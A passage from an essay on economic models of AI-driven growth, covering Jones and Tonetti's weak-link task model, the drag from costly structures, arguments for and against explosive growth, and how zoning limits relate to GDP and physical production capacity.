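Charles Jones has since tried to measure the effect with Christopher Tonetti. Their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), divides production into many essential tasks, and firms use people or machines for each one, whichever is cheaper. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, but they still have to till it.

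Because σ is below 1, plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. With two equally important tasks and σ at 0.5, total output is

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task. If both are 100, output is 50. If Y₁ rises without limit while Y₂ stays at 100, output approaches 100. Infinite progress on half of the tasks therefore only doubles output.

More generally, suppose that AI makes the work behind a share s of GDP infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Output then multiplies by

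(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar figure, 19%, from a later article by Jones, but in that article AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% for that larger share if σ is 0.2.

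The same formula also covers the case where construction is the only sector that doesn't improve. If the other 95% of the economy became infinitely productive and builders produced no more than before, GDP would rise to 3.6 times its old level with σ at 0.3, and to 20 times with σ at 0.5. Small differences in σ change the result greatly, and economists have no experience of such extreme scarcity from which to estimate it.

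### How they chose the numbers

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on studies of how easily machines replace labour in general. Most of these find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and the value for individual tasks should be lower. Evidence from computers also supports a low value. Computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power became vastly cheaper and more abundant. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would probably have spent a larger share of their income on it.

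The economists measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. The automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

A firm switches from people to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

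These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If tasks passed to machines only half as fast as estimated, the 3.6-point gap would shrink to 0.1 points. The economists also used their judgement to set one important number, the 0.5% a year by which people get better at their remaining tasks.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then model a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The table compares two scenarios from their March 2026 draft.

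| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Human tasks passing to machines at the start | 1.7% a year | about 4% a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

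Income could not become infinite in the real world, because land and energy would run short first. Still, the equations show that growth can explode despite weak links, though only once machines have taken over nearly all the essential tasks.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (h + x / (1 − σ)) / G

Here h is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and G is the economy's total growth rate. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth produces a larger one. With h at 0.5%, x at 1.7%, σ at 0.3 and G at 3%, Φ is close to 1. Jones and Tonetti's fuller calculation gives a Φ of 0.95 for past patterns and 2.06 for the computer industry.

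Even at 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19% a year if the human share of tasks kept shrinking towards zero. But this would take so long that growth over the next 75 years would look almost the same whether or not machines could eventually do every task.

The numbers have changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti put the gap between the rates at which machines and people improve at 5 points or more across industries in January, and at 3 points in March. Balsinde (2026), *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of their February talk, gives a delay of about 75 years before growth explodes. By May, growth in the fast version had become faster, while the slow version had hardly changed. In the slides for Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13% in a world of "Moore's Law everywhere", which the later criticism discussed below dates to 2040.

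Jones and Tonetti call their two futures extremes and expect something in between. Neither future includes land, zoning or permits, and human labour is the only scarce input in the model that machines can't reproduce. The model represents building as a set of tasks. One is rewiring a renovated building, which Jones and Tonetti say people will probably still do for several decades. If robots learned to do it, rewiring would no longer be a weak link in the model, even if the city still refused permission for the renovation.

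### What expensive buildings have cost so far

Choi and Lee measure the effect of buildings on growth more directly. They separate firms' equipment from their structures, such as offices and factories. Since 1970 equipment has become much cheaper relative to other things, while structures have become more expensive. In their model of the American economy, cheaper equipment added 1.32 percentage points to annual growth in output per person, and more expensive structures reduced it by 0.50 points.

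Most of the loss, 0.38 points, comes from businesses using less building space relative to their output. Another 0.06 points come from the higher cost of laboratories and research offices, and the last 0.06 from slower growth leaving less money for innovation. Losing half a point of growth a year for 50 years leaves output per person about 22% lower than it would otherwise be.

The United States has done worse than other rich countries on the prices of equipment and structures. If its prices had followed those of a typical rich country, growth in the model would have been 0.35 percentage points a year higher. Structures account for more than four fifths of this difference.

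The loss may be smaller than 0.50 points. It falls to about 0.25 points if the official price index misses as much improvement in building quality as Garcia and Molloy's largest estimate implies, or to about 0.4 points if businesses can replace structures with other inputs more easily than the basic model allows.

That last adjustment matters for forecasts of explosive growth. Choi and Lee estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 2.2 between structures and less skilled labour, and about 1.4 between this pair and the combination of equipment and skilled labour. Both are above 1, so businesses have so far responded to expensive buildings by using methods that rely less on them, and the drag has shrunk slightly over time. If these values held in an AI boom, structures would not become the kind of bottleneck in the first example.

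These estimates might not hold for a hundredfold increase in equipment, because they come from decades of gradual change. A company can respond to a 50% rise in rents by putting desks closer together or letting people work from home, but it can't make chips without a factory.

In the basic model, the drag on growth is proportional to how fast structure prices rise. If an AI boom made equipment prices fall and structure prices rise ten times as fast as they do now, cheaper equipment would add about 13 percentage points a year to growth and costlier structures would subtract about 5. This suggests that costlier structures would slow a boom considerably but not stop it.

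### The case for an explosion

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They find that many objections, including those based on physical limits and inputs that people can't produce more of, haven't been quantified. An economy short of land might still grow by 20% a year for decades, so scarce land alone doesn't rule out explosive growth. But they warn against putting much confidence in their estimate, because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

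*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of explosive growth, most of which rely on machines replacing labour and building more machines, as in the industrial explosion.

Epoch AI, a research group, built similar ideas into an interactive model, *GATE* (2025). It links investment in computing power and better algorithms to the automation of work, and then to growth. Users can change the assumptions, but the model has no separate housing sector or permitting system, so they can't test what would happen if machines could do all the building work while councils still approved only a few projects a year. A GATE forecast of fast growth is therefore not evidence that such limits wouldn't matter.

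Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, look at research rather than the whole economy. In their model, progress in one field helps others. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which then run better software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

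In one simulation where AI takes over all software research and only 5% of research in other fields, simulated output becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough.

The formula for Φ shows roughly how fast that would have to be. If capital's share of income stays stable, growth in income per person is about

h + x / (1 − σ)

With h at 0.5% and σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires x to be about 21%. Machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, 12 times the past rate, so the number left would halve roughly every three years. Software could perhaps do this for office work, but plumbing, wiring and roofing would require robots far better than any now working on building sites.

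### Criticisms of Jones and Tonetti, and Jones's answer

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the weak-link model leaves out what is new about AI. One omission is that companies choose what to work on. In the model, each new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. But if electricians became the main thing holding back the economy, a robot electrician would be worth trillions of dollars, and companies would concentrate on building one.

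Coey also suggests treating AI as a new kind of worker. Investment could then directly increase the supply of digital workers, easing the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model. The model also has no separate process by which AI improves AI. Coey accepts that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

These criticisms apply more strongly to office work than to building. Higher profits would draw engineers towards construction robots, but builders already have a strong reason to want them. Inventors also could not create more land in good locations or change the zoning.

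The blog Bayesian Investor made a blunter objection in July 2026. It accepts the model's structure but predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, including the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for decades. It also predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest version of the model. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

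The date for robots looks early, since Hyundai's humanoid isn't due to assemble even car parts until 2030. But the post is right that the timing of general-purpose robots explains most of the disagreement. Its claim that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human is too strong, because energy and land could also be weak links, and the harder it was to do without them, the more they would slow growth.

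Jones answers forecasts of a rapid explosion in growth by pointing to how long earlier technologies took. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to transform the economy. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after robot cars finished a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, despite all the new technology introduced in that time. Jones allows that the great inventions may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could do the same.

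Jones nevertheless concludes in the slides that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly", and that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. On this view, the critics are mainly wrong about timing. The evidence can't yet settle whether that is right. A century of steady growth is a good reason to doubt that growth will suddenly speed up, but none of the earlier inventions could do most cognitive work, and AI can already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

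A shortage of ideas may also not be what slows growth now. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who followed American firms for more than four decades and found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before and still turn those ideas into growth. Something else has slowed all firms at once, and EIG suggests that regulation, an ageing population or the slower spread of ideas between firms may be responsible. If so, millions of AI researchers would help less than most models predict, because more ideas would not remove these obstacles.

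### Expensive homes, GDP and physical power

People who say that housing will limit AI's effects may mean that homes will stay expensive, that GDP growth will stay low, or that a country won't be able to produce far more machines and weapons. Homes could stay expensive even if GDP grew quickly or the country produced far more machines and weapons.

Suppose that homes in a few desirable cities take 5% of national spending and that the law fixes their number. Productivity in the rest of the economy grows by 30% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between these homes and everything else, σ, is 0.8. After 20 years these homes take 16% of spending, so a typical one takes more than three times as much of the average income as before. GDP is still growing by 25% a year at that point.

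Low GDP growth doesn't imply low physical capacity either. In the earlier example where the stagnant sector's output was fixed, GDP growth had fallen to 0.6% after 20 years, but the rest of the economy was producing 190 times as much as at the start and still growing by 30% a year. This added little to GDP growth because those goods had become so cheap that they made up only 2% of spending. Low GDP growth does reflect the fact that people who already have plenty of machines gain little from more of them, but it is almost no guide to how many drones the country could build.

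Military production can grow while homebuilding falls, as happened in the United States during the Second World War. In April 1942 the government restricted most private homebuilding, and by 1944 housing starts were about four fifths lower than in 1941. Over the same years, annual output of military aircraft increased several-fold, to about 96,000 in 1944. Workers moving to war plants struggled to find housing, which made the war effort harder, but the government could put them in dormitories and trailers.

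Weak links may cause some of AI's dangers to arrive before its benefits. Jones points out that an economy that depends on every link is easy to damage, since an attacker has to break only one. A criminal with an AI that programs better than any human could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory without any new construction.

Physical capacity does depend on some kinds of construction. Robots need factories, and factories need mines, power stations and grid connections. Binder's doubling time of well under two years includes the time needed to build these, but not the time needed to get permission. If every new power station took ten years to approve, machines could not multiply that fast, however cheap they were.

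Even so, the rules that keep homes expensive in San Francisco need not stop a factory in Texas or a solar farm in the desert. Factories, like data centres, can be built wherever they are welcome and can get power. A national government that wanted more weapons could also override local objections far more easily than it could persuade homeowners to accept lower house prices. And one country's limits don't bind the rest of the world. If American permits held back power stations while China kept building them, that would change where the machines were made and which country had the most of them.
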